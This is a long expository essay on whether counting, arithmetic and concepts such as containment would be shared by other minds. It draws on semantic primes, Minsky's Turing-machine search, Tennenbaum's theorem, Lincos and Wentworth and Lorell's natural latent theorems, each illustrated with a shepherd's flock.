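If the list is right, several of the concepts in the shepherd's problem are common to all human languages. The Pano languages fit the list well, since most of them have established number words only for "one" and "two". But the Pirahã probably have no word for exactly one, and INSIDE is doubtful because some Australian languages don't separate "in" from "under". BIG and SMALL look safer, because the evidence against the other entries doesn't affect them.

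Supporters of the list can answer that one word may have several meanings, so a language could express INSIDE with a word that also means "under". The charts similarly list two English words, "other" and "else", for a single prime. Such allowances are reasonable, since English words have several meanings too, but they make the theory harder to refute. NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Semantic primes* summarises a 2014 paper in which Goddard and Wierzbicka recommend the primes as a vocabulary for analysing little-described languages. Using the primes this way risks circularity, because a linguist who looks for a word for each of 65 listed meanings is more likely to find them than one who begins without a list.

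The list leaves out any meaning that people can build from simpler ones, however common it is, so the absence of FULL doesn't show that some languages have no word for it. We can express "the jug is full" using only primes such as INSIDE, MORE, NOT and CAN, by saying that something is inside the jug and there can't be more inside it. A mind that understood those words could work out what "full" means without ever having seen a jug, and Atiyah's jellyfish might learn it from having a full stomach.

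## Whether arithmetic has simple rivals another mind might find instead

A mind with nothing to count might still discover arithmetic by trying out simple procedures, if arithmetic is among the first things they produce. Marvin Minsky, an American computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued this in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He called his arguments "very weak", but they lead to a testable claim that nothing else simple resembles arithmetic. If so, a mind that finds something like arithmetic must have found our arithmetic.

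### Minsky's search

Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to list all possible computer programs, starting with the simplest, and see what each one did. They used Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that read and write symbols, one at a time, on a tape divided into squares. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters, based on its current state and the symbol in front of it.

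They tried a few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most repeated the same steps in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, again and again. Minsky called these A-machines and thought that any growing mind would have to come across some. A "B-machine", which counted in a similar but not identical way, would be so much more complicated that a mind would find many A-machines first.

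He explained the result with what he called the sparseness principle. When fairly simple processes produce two similar things, "those things will tend to be identical". There are only a few short sets of rules, and each has a vast number of consequences. If we change one of those consequences slightly, probably no short set of rules produces the altered version.

Minsky invited readers to try altering arithmetic. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 = 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and we have to decide what 5 + 5 is. Once everything is consistent again, we have only renamed the old numbers. Or suppose we make two numbers equal, say 139 and 145. Then 6 = 0, and 4 + 5 = 3.

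As a schoolboy he also spent days looking for an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, failed to find one, and wrongly concluded that none exists. One can be built from three directions on a flat surface, each at 120 degrees to the others, so that one step in each brings a walker back to where she started. We add by combining steps and multiply by adding angles, and all the usual laws of addition and multiplication hold. But this system contains the ordinary whole numbers, positive and negative, so it is more an extension of arithmetic than a rival to it.

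### Clocks and wheels

Minsky's argument about 139 and 145 relies on subtraction. Subtracting 139 from both sides of 145 = 139 gives 6 = 0, but a creature that could only add would have no reason to do that. It could count as we do up to 138, then cycle through 139 to 144. For this creature 4 + 5 would still be 9, and if it had 37 sheep it would never notice anything odd.

One system simpler than arithmetic has a highest number. For someone who counts "one, two, three, many", two plus two is many, and many plus one is still many. This system resembles arithmetic and is consistent. It is a counterexample to Minsky's thesis that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary".

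If we do allow subtraction, the result is arithmetic modulo 6, in which the only numbers are 0 to 5 and adding one to 5 gives 0. Modular arithmetic suits things that repeat in a cycle, such as hours and days of the week. Computer processors also add whole numbers this way, usually modulo 2⁶⁴. Minsky was therefore too harsh in calling such systems "utterly useless for keeping track of real things", though he granted that they have some use in abstract mathematics.

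Modular arithmetic can keep track of sheep. Instead of a bucket, a shepherd could use a wheel with six positions, turning it one place forward for each sheep that leaves the fold and one place back for each that returns. If the wheel isn't back at zero in the evening, some sheep are missing. The method fails only if the number missing is a multiple of six. A wheel with 50 positions would never fail for a flock of 37.

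A wheel is also simpler than an endless counter, in the sense that it needs only a fixed number of states, while a counter needs an unlimited tape. Minsky's search probably produced many such wheels. A machine that repeats the same six steps for ever is counting modulo 6, if it counts at all. Minsky dismissed these looping machines as useless, so his finding that all the interesting machines count depends partly on his decision to exclude them.

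His better argument for ordinary counting is that it is part of every process that can produce "an endless chain of different things". Any such chain has a first member, a second and so on, so its members match the whole numbers one-to-one. A wheel can't number them all, because it runs out of positions and starts again. But flocks are finite, so this argument makes ordinary counting inevitable only for a mind that cares about endless chains.

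### Later searches

Joosten, Soler-Toscano and Zenil (2011) later examined far more small machines than Minsky had, though not to test his claim. In *Program-size versus Time complexity*, they ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols on each input from 0 to 20. The machines computed only 74 different functions. Five patterns of running time covered 92.65% of the machines, and 1,055 machines left the tape unchanged. These results agree with Minsky's finding that simple machines behave in very few ways.

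But modular arithmetic appears among the two-state machines too. At least one of them stops if its input is odd and runs forever if it is even, so it distinguishes numbers modulo 2. Telling odd from even is therefore about as easy to find by chance as anything in Minsky's list.

Joosten and colleagues had to decide how to write numbers on the tape before they could say what any machine computed. They represented an input *x* by a row of *x* + 1 ones, and when they read the output as a number, they read it in binary. Under these rules, a machine that does nothing to its tape turns 20 into 2,097,151, because a row of 21 ones is the binary form of 2²¹ − 1. Whether that machine is idle or computing a rapidly growing function depends on how people read the tape. The same doubt applies to an A-machine, since someone who saw its row of symbols getting longer might say that it was drawing a line.

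A much larger search ended in 2024. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) worked out which of 181,385,789 machines with five states and two symbols eventually stop when they start on a blank tape. The longest-running of those that stop takes 47,176,870 steps. A computer checked the whole proof. No general method worked for thirteen of the machines, so the researchers had to prove separately that each one never stops.

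Some of the thirteen count in unfamiliar ways. One keeps two counters in a notation based on the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two), in which 11 is 8 + 3. Another uses a disguised form of Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which only one digit changes at each step, so that 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 00, 01, 11 and 10. These are different notations for the same whole numbers, and a machine that uses one of them goes through the same sequence as an A-machine, which is what Minsky would have predicted. A third machine instead behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop.

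None of these searches can tell us whether a mind needs units, because Turing machines already have them. The tape is divided into squares, each square holds one symbol, and the machine takes one step at a time. A search through such machines for something that counts therefore starts in a world already divided into units, unlike the ocean around Atiyah's jellyfish.

Minsky gave a separate reason for expecting minds to divide the world into things. If a scene has 50 features that can each be present or absent, there are about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) possible combinations. A mind that treated each scene as an undivided whole would hardly ever see the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it picks out objects, it can recognise one of them even when everything else has changed. This is a good reason to have units, but it leaves open which ones.

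### Computing without numbers

A mind might be able to do everything it can do with arithmetic in some other way. Wolfram argues that most useful computation has no particular connection with numbers. He starts with his cellular automata and asks how we could predict a distant row of cells without working out all the rows before it. If the pattern repeats every seven rows, we can use modular arithmetic. Dividing 1,000 by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, so row 1,000 looks the same as row 6.

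Other patterns are nested, with triangles inside larger triangles. To predict a row of one of these, we write the row number in binary and treat it as a string of separate digits, which Wolfram says makes it a "number in name only". We then combine such strings with an operation called XOR, which compares them digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ. For example, combining 110 with 011 gives 101, so if we read the strings as numbers, 6 and 3 give 5.

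XOR is simple and useful, and it obeys several of the same laws as addition, but a shepherd couldn't use it in place of addition to combine flocks. XOR of any string of bits with itself gives all zeros, so two flocks of three sheep would give a total of zero.

Wolfram's other example is transport. A railway that runs a train every 15 minutes is easy to describe with numbers. With enough computing power, we could instead collect everyone's travel plans and send vehicles where they would be most useful. This might serve passengers better, but the vehicles would follow no timetable, and numbers wouldn't help much in describing their movements. He expects societies to rely less on numbers as they hand more decisions to computers.

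The dispatching system would still have to avoid sending five people to a car with four seats. It could do this by assigning each passenger a seat and checking whether anyone is left over, much as the shepherd matches sheep with pebbles. So Wolfram's example makes a good case that a sophisticated system could manage without numerals or timetables, but it would still need one-to-one matching.

It is also hard to say when a computation is free of numbers. *Minsky the Theorist* (2016) describes a theorem that Minsky published in 1967 about a machine with two counters, which can only add one to a counter, subtract one or check for zero. If we encode the input suitably, this machine can compute anything that any computer can. It could therefore run Wolfram's dispatching system, though very slowly. But many systems that have no counters can also compute anything a counter machine can. The theorem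 shows that counting is enough for all computation, not that all computation involves counting.

### What logic adds

Minsky's evidence came from a few thousand machines and his own attempts to alter arithmetic. Logicians have a stronger result, which covers every possible rival that obeys the Peano axioms, the basic facts about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. These axioms include the successor rule and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it. A model of the axioms is any collection of objects, with its own addition and multiplication, for which all the axioms are true.

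The axioms of arithmetic have other models besides the ordinary numbers. ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* gives a short argument. We add to the axioms an endless list of statements about some number *x*: *x* is not 0, *x* is not 1, *x* is not 2 and so on. Any finite part of this list is true of a large enough ordinary number. According to the compactness theorem, a standard result in logic, if every finite part of a set of statements has a model, so does the whole set. There is therefore a model of the axioms that contains an *x* we could never reach by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding one. It also contains *x* + 1, *x* − 1 and 2*x*.

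Logicians call such models non-standard. Each contains a copy of the ordinary numbers, in which 2 + 2 is still 4, followed by extra numbers larger than all of these. Infinitely many different non-standard models are countable, meaning that we could label their members 0, 1, 2 and so on.

In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no countable non-standard model has computable addition or multiplication. However we label its members, no program can take the labels of any two and work out the label of their sum, or of their product. Smith (2011), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, sets out the proof for addition, which runs roughly as follows:

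- Number all computer programs, and run each one on its own number. Put it in group A if it answers 0 and in group B if it answers 1. No program can reliably separate the groups by answering 1 for everything in A and 0 for everything in B. If we ran it on its own number and it answered 1, it would be in B and should have answered 0. If it answered 0, it would be in A and should have answered 1.
- An ordinary number above 0 has finitely many prime factors, but a non-standard one can have infinitely many. Every non-standard model contains a number *a* that is divisible by the *n*th prime if program *n* is in A, and not divisible by it if program *n* is in B.
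- Suppose that a program could add in this model. To find out whether *a* is divisible by 5, it could try one number *c* after another until *c* + *c* + *c* + *c* + *c* was either equal to *a* or short of it by 1, 2, 3 or 4. It would eventually find one, because the axioms guarantee that we can always divide and get a remainder.
- It could do the same for every other prime, and so separate A from B. But no program can do that, so no program can add in this model.

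If a mind can do only what some program could do, and its arithmetic obeys the Peano axioms, it must add the way we do. This supports Minsky's view that arithmetic is rigid, without relying on anyone's judgement about which machines are interesting.

However, a mind might not accept all the axioms. Arithmetic modulo 6 breaks the axiom that 0 follows no number, and it is easy to compute. A weaker theory called Q, which leaves out induction, also allows rivals. The Open Logic Project's *Computable Models of Arithmetic* describes one with a single extra number, which is larger than every number, including itself. Multiplying it by anything except zero leaves it unchanged. This extra number is rather like "countless", and a program can easily calculate with it.

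The theorem also depends on which ideas we treat as basic. Smith notes that in some non-standard models a program can tell which of two numbers is larger, even though it can't add them. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, restated all of Peano arithmetic in different basic terms, so that it had a computable non-standard model. He recast the numbers as finite sets and replaced membership with a relation S between three things, where *x* is a member of *y* if S(*x*, *y*, *z*) is true for every *z*. A program can check S for any particular *z*, but to establish membership in this way it would have to check infinitely many.

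Maia (2026) showed in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem* that such computable models still exist if we add to the axioms all true statements up to any fixed level of logical complexity. They disappear only if we add every true statement of arithmetic, as Pakhomov had proved. An alien could therefore have a non-standard arithmetic whose basic facts it could always work out. But if it used those facts to define addition, Tennenbaum's theorem would apply again, and the alien would have no general method for adding.

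Philosophers disagree about whether Tennenbaum's theorem explains how anyone can think about the ordinary numbers instead of a non-standard model. Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, suggest that it does, because people know how to add by manipulating signs, and only the ordinary numbers can be added that way. Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, object that a computation has to end after finitely many steps, so someone who doubts that we have a definite idea of "finite" will also doubt that we have a definite idea of "computable". *Models and Computability* takes the theorem as evidence for the opposite conclusion, that what counts as computable may depend on the model.

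Smith thinks it makes sense to ask whether aliens who accept something like the Peano axioms are talking about our numbers, but doubts that it makes sense to ask this about ourselves. In any case, a non-standard arithmetic would differ from ours only over numbers that no one could reach by counting, so an alien who used one would still agree with the shepherd about 37 sheep.

### Meeting as strangers

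In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for radio messages to extraterrestrials. It begins with counting. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) explains that Freudenthal represents a number *n* by *n* pulses. He introduces a sign for "equals" by sending many examples with the sign between two groups of pulses, such as five pulses, the sign and five more pulses. He then builds from arithmetic to more abstract ideas, including social ones.

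Juba and Sudan object that Freudenthal relies on a "humanlike" recipient and never makes clear how many examples are enough. His examples of equality would also all be true if the sign for "equals" meant "is no greater than" or "is the same modulo 6 as". Later messages could correct such a mistake, but only if the recipient already treated pulses as units. Minsky was more optimistic because he thought both sides would arrive at the simplest meaning first. That would help rule out meanings much more complicated than the intended one, but "is no greater than" is hardly more complicated than "equals".

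Juba and Sudan propose an alternative that doesn't require the two sides to share any meanings. Bob, a human, wants to solve a difficult problem, and Alice, an extraterrestrial, can help. Bob doesn't know her language, so he goes through all possible programs for talking to her. He uses each one to question her and tests whether her replies prove the answer to his problem. If they don't, he moves on to the next. He is very unlikely to accept a wrong answer, because he can check the proof himself.

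Juba and Sudan proved that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Alice has to be helpful, meaning that someone who knew how to talk to her could get the answer, whatever had been said before. For problems outside this class, every method Bob could use will fail with some helpful Alice, because he can't check enough of what she tells him.

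The method is extremely slow. If Alice ignores any message that doesn't begin with a password of 40 binary digits, Bob may have to try about a trillion passwords, and each further digit doubles the number. Juba and Sudan proved that, on a standard assumption about how hard these problems are, no method can avoid this kind of delay if Alice's language could be anything. If Alice and Bob already shared a few concepts, such as the whole numbers, Bob might have far fewer possibilities to try.

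Even when he succeeds, Bob may not have learned what Alice means. In Juba and Sudan's example, one of two speakers has swapped "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "anticlockwise". They could have a conversation that made perfect sense to both without ever discovering the difference. The setup also assumes that Alice and Bob take turns sending strings made from two symbols, so it has units built in, as Turing machines do.

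The shepherd could let an alien guard the gate and signal each evening whether all the sheep were back. He could check the signal against his bucket without knowing how the alien had worked it out. If the alien used a wheel with six positions, he might not find out until an evening when exactly six sheep were missing.

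## When two minds must share a concept: the natural latent theorems applied to counting

An alien guarding the shepherd's gate could give the right signal every evening and still think about the flock in a completely different way. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a simpler case, in which two minds would give the same odds on any bet about a series of numbers, but one thinks the numbers come from rolls of a loaded die, while the other predicts them with a complicated neural network. Two minds can therefore agree about what will happen without having the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one mind can still be sure that a second mind has the information contained in the first mind's concept.

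### What two observations have in common

A latent is a variable that a mind doesn't observe directly but uses in its model of the world to explain what it does observe. If we think a die is loaded, the way it is loaded is a latent. Wentworth and Lorell consider two observations, *X* and *Y*, and define two properties a latent may have.

The first is mediation. A latent *L* mediates between *X* and *Y* if, once we know *L*, learning *X* tells us nothing more about *Y*. In symbols,

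*P*(*X*, *Y* | *L*) = *P*(*X* | *L*) × *P*(*Y* | *L*)

where the upright line means "given". A run of sixes makes us expect more sixes if we don't know how the die is loaded. Someone who knows exactly how it is loaded learns nothing from earlier rolls about later ones, so the loading mediates between them.

The other property is redundancy. A latent *R* is redundant if we can work it out from *X* alone and also from *Y* alone. One of the paper's examples is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which we can find from any small patch of the bicycle.

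A natural latent mediates between the observations and is redundant across them, so it contains all the information they share and nothing else. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes two latents that each meet only one of these conditions. A complete record of *X* and *Y* mediates, because it leaves nothing to learn about either, but we generally can't reconstruct it from *X* alone. A latent that always has the same value is redundant, because we know its value without observing anything, but it explains nothing about how *X* and *Y* are related.

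Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as an example of a natural latent. If a gas has settled in a closed container, we can estimate its temperature very precisely from any small portion of it. Once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion by measuring those in another, provided that the portions aren't too close together. A mind that had never felt heat might think of the average energy of the molecules instead. It would still have the same latent, because each quantity determines the other.

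### Why one latent determines another

The central theorem is that if *L* mediates between *X* and *Y*, and *R* is redundant, then *L* determines *R*.

To see why, suppose that *L* did not determine *R*, so that for some value of *L*, *R* could still be either 3 or 4. We can work out *R* from either *X* or *Y*, so each would sometimes give 3 and sometimes 4. But *X* and *Y* are independent given *L*, so there would be some chance of *X* giving 3 while *Y* gave 4. That is impossible, because both always give the same value of *R*.

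Suppose the shepherd and the alien make the same predictions about *X* and *Y*, and each has a latent that fully explains how *X* and *Y* are related. If the shepherd's latent is natural, it is redundant, so the alien's latent must determine it. The shepherd can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how the alien thinks. If the alien's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other.

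Only a natural latent gives the shepherd this guarantee. The alien might memorise *X*, which counts as a mediator because someone who already knows *X* learns nothing by seeing it again. The guarantee covers this case only if we can work out the shepherd's latent from *X* alone. The alien might instead memorise *Y*, so we must also be able to work out the latent from *Y* alone. The shepherd's latent must therefore be redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

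If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, so does its conclusion. In a worked example, Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats the process. Unless the coin is almost fair, she will very probably get the same result both times. If every degree of bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other. (A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.) The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

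This argument is the nearest thing to a proof of claim (c), that every sufficiently capable mind acquires the concept. The claim is not true by definition, because "capable" here means able to predict and explain observations, whether or not the mind can count.

### Information that lasts

Wentworth's earlier Telephone Theorem suggests where to look for natural latents. In a long chain of states where each depends only on the one before, information about the first state eventually either passes almost perfectly from each state to the next or disappears. Wentworth's box of elastic balls fits this pattern because collisions change neither the total energy nor the number of balls.

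These quantities don't depend on anyone keeping track of them. Energy obeys the same law in parts of the universe that humans will never see, as a reply under an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out. But the Telephone Theorem sets no limit on how much information lasts. In a museum where nobody moves anything, almost all the information about the first day is still there on the last day.

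### A flock of identical sheep

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorems to counting, but we can, using the shepherd's flock. Suppose between zero and eight sheep spend the day in a field, the number varies from day to day, and all sheep look alike. We see the field once in the morning and once in the evening. No sheep arrives or leaves in between, but they wander so much that their morning positions don't help predict their evening positions.

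The number of sheep is redundant because we can work it out from either view. It also mediates between the views, because once we know there are six sheep, the morning view can't help us predict anything else about the evening. The number is therefore a natural latent, and any mind that can predict and explain the two views must have information that determines it.

A mind could explain both views without thinking of the flock as a collection of sheep. If every sheep weighs 60 kilograms, a mind that deals only in continuous quantities could use the total weight of 360 kilograms. Another could count 24 legs, and Putnam's Polish Logician, who counts every combination of sheep as an object, could count 63 objects. Each of these figures determines the others, so the theorem treats them all as the same latent. Minds that use these different units would still share a concept.

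But they might have very little else in common. A mind could satisfy the theorem by giving each of the nine possible flock sizes its own unrelated name, without knowing which flocks are larger or that adding a sheep always produces the next size (the successor rule). It also might not see anything in common between six sheep and six pebbles. Such a mind could sort flocks by number, but the theorem doesn't imply that it could do any arithmetic.

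### Eight sheep with names

Real shepherds can often tell their sheep apart. Suppose there are eight easily recognised sheep, and each is in the field on any given day with probability 1/2, independently of the others. There are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations, so it takes 8 bits to say which sheep are there. The morning and evening views share exactly these 8 bits, because the same sheep are there both times.

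The number of sheep contains much less information. There is one way for no sheep to be there, 8 ways for one, 28 for two, 56 for three and 70 for four, and then the figures repeat in reverse. If *p*ₖ is the probability that there are *k* sheep, the information in the number is

−Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ ≈ 2.54 bits

We can still work out the number from either view, but it no longer mediates. If we know only that there are four sheep, 70 combinations are possible, and looking at the field in the morning tells us which one to expect in the evening. On average, the number leaves 5.46 of the 8 shared bits unexplained. The number is therefore no longer a natural latent, but the list of sheep is.

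A small change in what we can observe is enough to change which variable is the natural latent. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* makes a similar point about a field of short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. Species is a natural latent there because we can tell it from either height or colour, but only relative to those observations. If someone painted all the tulips blue, we would need a new model. Similarly, putting numbered ear tags on identical sheep would make the list the natural latent instead of the number of sheep.

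The number is still redundant, though, so every mediator determines it. A shepherd who remembers that Bess, Dot and Fern are in the field has enough information to work out that there are three sheep. But he may never work it out, because he can check that they are all back by going through their names.

The theorem also doesn't single out number from the other things he could work out from the list. He could answer about 10⁷⁷ different yes-or-no questions, including whether Bess is there without Dot, and only 512 of them depend on the number alone. He can have the information to answer them all without having a concept for each.

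The alien could use the whole morning view as its latent, so a photograph of the flock would be enough. A photograph determines the number of sheep, but a mind could store one without having a concept of number, because storing it doesn't require sorting flocks by number or expecting anything of them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the number would be easy to extract, since a mind could hold the information in a form too scrambled for it ever to use.

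For a large flock, a mind with little memory might have reason to store the number of sheep rather than a list of which ones are present. If each of 1,000 sheep is present with probability 1/2, the list takes 1,000 bits and the number only about 6. Wentworth and Lorell expect that minds with limited capacity will often use natural latents, though they haven't proved it. Here that would favour the list, so a mind would need to care more about the total than about particular sheep to have reason to keep only the number.

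### When the number is natural again

If we compare the recognisable sheep with the shepherd's bucket, the number becomes a natural latent again. Let *X* be the pebbles in the bucket and *Y* the sheep outside the fold. We can work out the number from either. Once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the flock from the pebbles, because nobody can tell from a pebble whether Bess is out. The bucket and the flock share only the 2.54 bits of information in the number.

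To explain how the bucket and the flock are related, an alien would therefore need information that determines the number. But the two are related in this way only because the shepherd matched pebbles with sheep. The example shows how a tally can give other minds a reason to think about number, but not how the first mind came to make a tally.

Number can be a natural latent even without a tally. Electrons have no separate identities, so no mind could keep a list of them, however sharp its senses. And if an alien can't tell sheep apart, their number is the natural latent between its own two views of the field. The shepherd could work out the alien's number from his list, but the alien couldn't reconstruct the list from the number.

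### Water and sealed tins

The same reasoning applies to volume. Suppose we see some water in one vessel in the morning and in another in the evening, after someone has poured it without spilling any. The vessels vary at random, and we can see their shapes. We can calculate the water's volume from either view, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the second view from the first, so volume is a natural latent. Fullness is not, because pouring can change it. If all the vessels were identical, the water's height and volume would be the same latent. If the amount of dye in the water also varied, pouring would preserve that too, and the natural latent would be the volume and the amount of dye together, just as it was the whole list when we could recognise the sheep.

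Containment can be a natural latent too. Suppose a pebble is in one of two sealed glass jars, and someone shakes them all day. The shaking erases every trace of where the pebble lay within its jar, but the pebble stays in the same jar. We can tell which jar that is by looking in either the morning or the evening, and it accounts for everything the two views share about the pebble's position.

### Where the guarantee stops

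The guarantee applies only if both minds make the same predictions about the observations, which two real minds seldom do exactly. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell say they don't yet know how to allow for small disagreements. In a practical test, they had a computer program sort about 150 iris flowers into clusters twice, from different starting points. Each sorting contained about 1.57 bits of information per flower. Knowing a flower's cluster in one sorting left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its cluster in the other. This was within the limits of 0.37 and 0.44 bits that they had calculated by ignoring any difference in predictions. But both sortings came from the same program, and a shepherd and an alien would have much less in common.

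The minds must also agree on how to divide what they observe. In the sheep examples, the division was between morning and evening. Suppose we instead compare the left and right halves of the field at a single moment, with identical sheep. The total number of sheep is then no longer a natural latent. It isn't redundant, because we can't work it out by looking at one half. It also doesn't mediate between the halves, because if we know there are six sheep in all and see four on the left, we can infer that there are two on the right.

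Wentworth is willing to assume that different minds agree about which things are near each other in space and time. That is plausible, but both of these divisions respect nearness, so the assumption doesn't determine which of them another mind would use.

Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both observations and accounts for everything they share. Two quick glances at a flock usually don't meet this condition. An observer who can only estimate numbers might judge a flock of 37 birds to be 33 in the morning and 41 in the evening. The true number explains why the two estimates tend to be similar, but we can't recover it from either.

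Combining observations can help. A single roll of a loaded die reveals little about how it is loaded, but Wentworth and Lorell note that two batches of 500 rolls will give nearly the same answer. Similarly, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.15 could look at the 37 sheep 1,000 times and average the estimates. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the average would round to 37 about 99.6% of the time. A crow with that Weber fraction would therefore need hundreds of looks to learn what a shepherd learns by counting once.

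## How far senses, goals and survival select the concepts

A crow could learn that the shepherd has 37 sheep by looking at the flock hundreds of times, but it has no obvious reason to do so. The natural latent theorems describe what information a mind must have to explain what it observes, not what it will do with that information. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that this depends mostly on the mind, and that two minds form the same concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, physical limits and goals. It warns that a hypothesis about shared concepts with so many conditions comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

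### The game on the board

The essay's best example is its six-by-six board of black and white squares, because a player's memory or goal can change while everything else stays the same. A player with plenty of memory can store 72 rules, one for each square in each colour, and needs no concept of any region.

A player with little memory needs a shorter set of rules. If it wants a black top half and a white bottom half, four rules are enough, one for each colour in each half. Four are also enough if it wants a white rim and a black middle, but those rules refer to "rim" and "middle" instead of the top and bottom halves.

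These two pairs of concepts are unrelated. The top and bottom halves each have 18 squares, eight of them in the middle, so knowing which half a square is in gives no clue to whether it is on the rim.

But the board has very little structure for a player to discover. If each square starts as black or white at random, independently of the others, no part of the board carries information about any other, so there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise. The board does determine which squares are next to each other, and both players need to know that because they can move only one square at a time. A flock has much more structure, since the number of sheep in a closed field stays the same from morning to evening regardless of what anyone wants.

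A different goal could also make counting necessary. Suppose a third player scored only by leaving exactly 18 black squares anywhere on the board. It would have no use for halves or rims, but it would need some kind of tally.

One commenter on the essay proposed putting both original players on the same board. The players want the same colour on 18 squares and opposite colours on the other 18, so each would benefit from predicting what the other will flip. The commenter expects both to learn all four concepts, despite their different goals. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that goals must match, but each player would learn the other's concepts only because the other uses them. The essay similarly points out that humans can understand the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar, but only after years of deliberate study.

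### Why general minds might still agree

The main reply under the essay accepts that two minds need similar surroundings to share concepts, but argues that they don't need similar senses or goals if they are capable and general enough. GreaterWrong's copy of the discussion doesn't name the reply's author. According to the reply, a mind could simulate every particle instead of using summaries, but it might need exponentially more computing power or data. It could also use a summary that doesn't fit the world, but its predictions would be wrong. The reply concludes that any efficient and correct reasoning relies on natural abstractions. The game doesn't test this, because even 72 rules require little computing power or data.

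Another commenter defended the claim about senses by citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak using her other senses. Her case shows that a human mind can learn many concepts in an unusual way. It is weaker evidence about aliens, because her teachers already had the concepts.

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto 2024), a conversation with Wentworth, Martín Soto suggested that the pressure of a gas is a useful concept only to creatures interested in large-scale patterns, and not to someone who cares about the position of one particular particle. Wentworth answered that people can't just choose what to keep track of. Collisions magnify tiny differences so quickly that ordinary measurements soon become useless for predicting where a single particle will be. Pressure, volume and temperature still summarise everything that can be predicted about the later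 state from the earlier measurements, even for someone interested in only one particle.

The same is true of the field of identical, wandering sheep. A shepherd might want to know where one particular sheep will be standing in the evening, but the only useful thing he can learn from the morning view alone is the number of sheep. His goal doesn't change which information lasts, though it can make him lose interest in that information, and Wentworth agreed that a mind may always discard more information.

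Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on an observer's senses, and Wentworth agreed. But Wentworth thinks some goals push minds towards the same concepts anyway. His example is a game in which the players find out how to win only near the end. Until then, they all have reason to gather resources and information and to make tools with many uses. Such a game rewards learning many concepts and picking up new ones quickly. Soto added that minds able to build instruments, such as thermal cameras, can overcome the limits of their senses, so their concepts should become more alike.

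This argument supports a weaker version of claim (c), in which every sufficiently capable mind can acquire the concept when it needs it. Wentworth similarly says that humans don't keep track of every natural abstraction around them but can learn almost any of them if necessary. The Pirahã, who apparently have no exact number for nine objects, are a counterexample only to the stronger version.

The essay's author challenged anyone who still disagreed to name any abstraction and let him design a mind without it. One commenter thought the answer was obvious and listed the counting numbers, "bigger", "smaller", "empty" and "full". The author could easily design a mind without these concepts if its goals were very simple, like those of a bacterium. It would be harder to design one that lacked them and still did well at a wide range of tasks.

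### Shared physics and shared scale

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position between these two. It accepts that different minds often arrive at the same concepts, and explains this mainly by their need to save effort. Computing uses energy, so any mind in our universe benefits from short descriptions. An exact description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but for many purposes its position and momentum are enough. Arithmetic also saves effort, because someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it separately for apples, sheep and coins.

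The essay then discusses how much of their surroundings two minds share. Shared physics, it argues, would probably be enough for arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects, but containers and liquids also require a similar scale and way of acting. Senses also matter, since a creature that relies on smell will form some concepts that one relying on sight won't. Aliens who came to study the Earth would also share much of our environment, and might acquire the concepts of a chair, money and a promise.

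The essay disagrees with Wentworth about what agreement between learners proves. If two learners face similar pressures in similar surroundings, we should expect them to form similar concepts, so their agreement can't show by itself whether a concept reflects the world's structure or a feature the learners share. For example, bees and chicks both associate small numbers with the left. The essay accepts that the natural latent theorems identify some cases where the world's structure determines the summary, but says they don't establish which concepts a particular learner will use.

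One commenter found the distinction less clear than the essay suggests. The commenter argued that practically every mind needs to predict well and to save time and memory, so a concept that results from those pressures alone is about as natural as anyone could ask. The commenter agreed that the hypothesis would lose much of its interest if minds had to share more than that. The need to save effort may be enough to make a mind generalise counting from sheep to coins, but not enough to give it a use for an open bucket.

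Another commenter raised a difficulty with treating concepts as clusters of similar things, as Yudkowsky does with birds. Whether things count as similar depends on how we describe them. Computers can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and lightness. Two greys, one with a trace of red and the other with a trace of blue, are almost identical in the first system but have very different hues in the second. So minds might agree on their clusters only because they happen to measure similarity in the same way.

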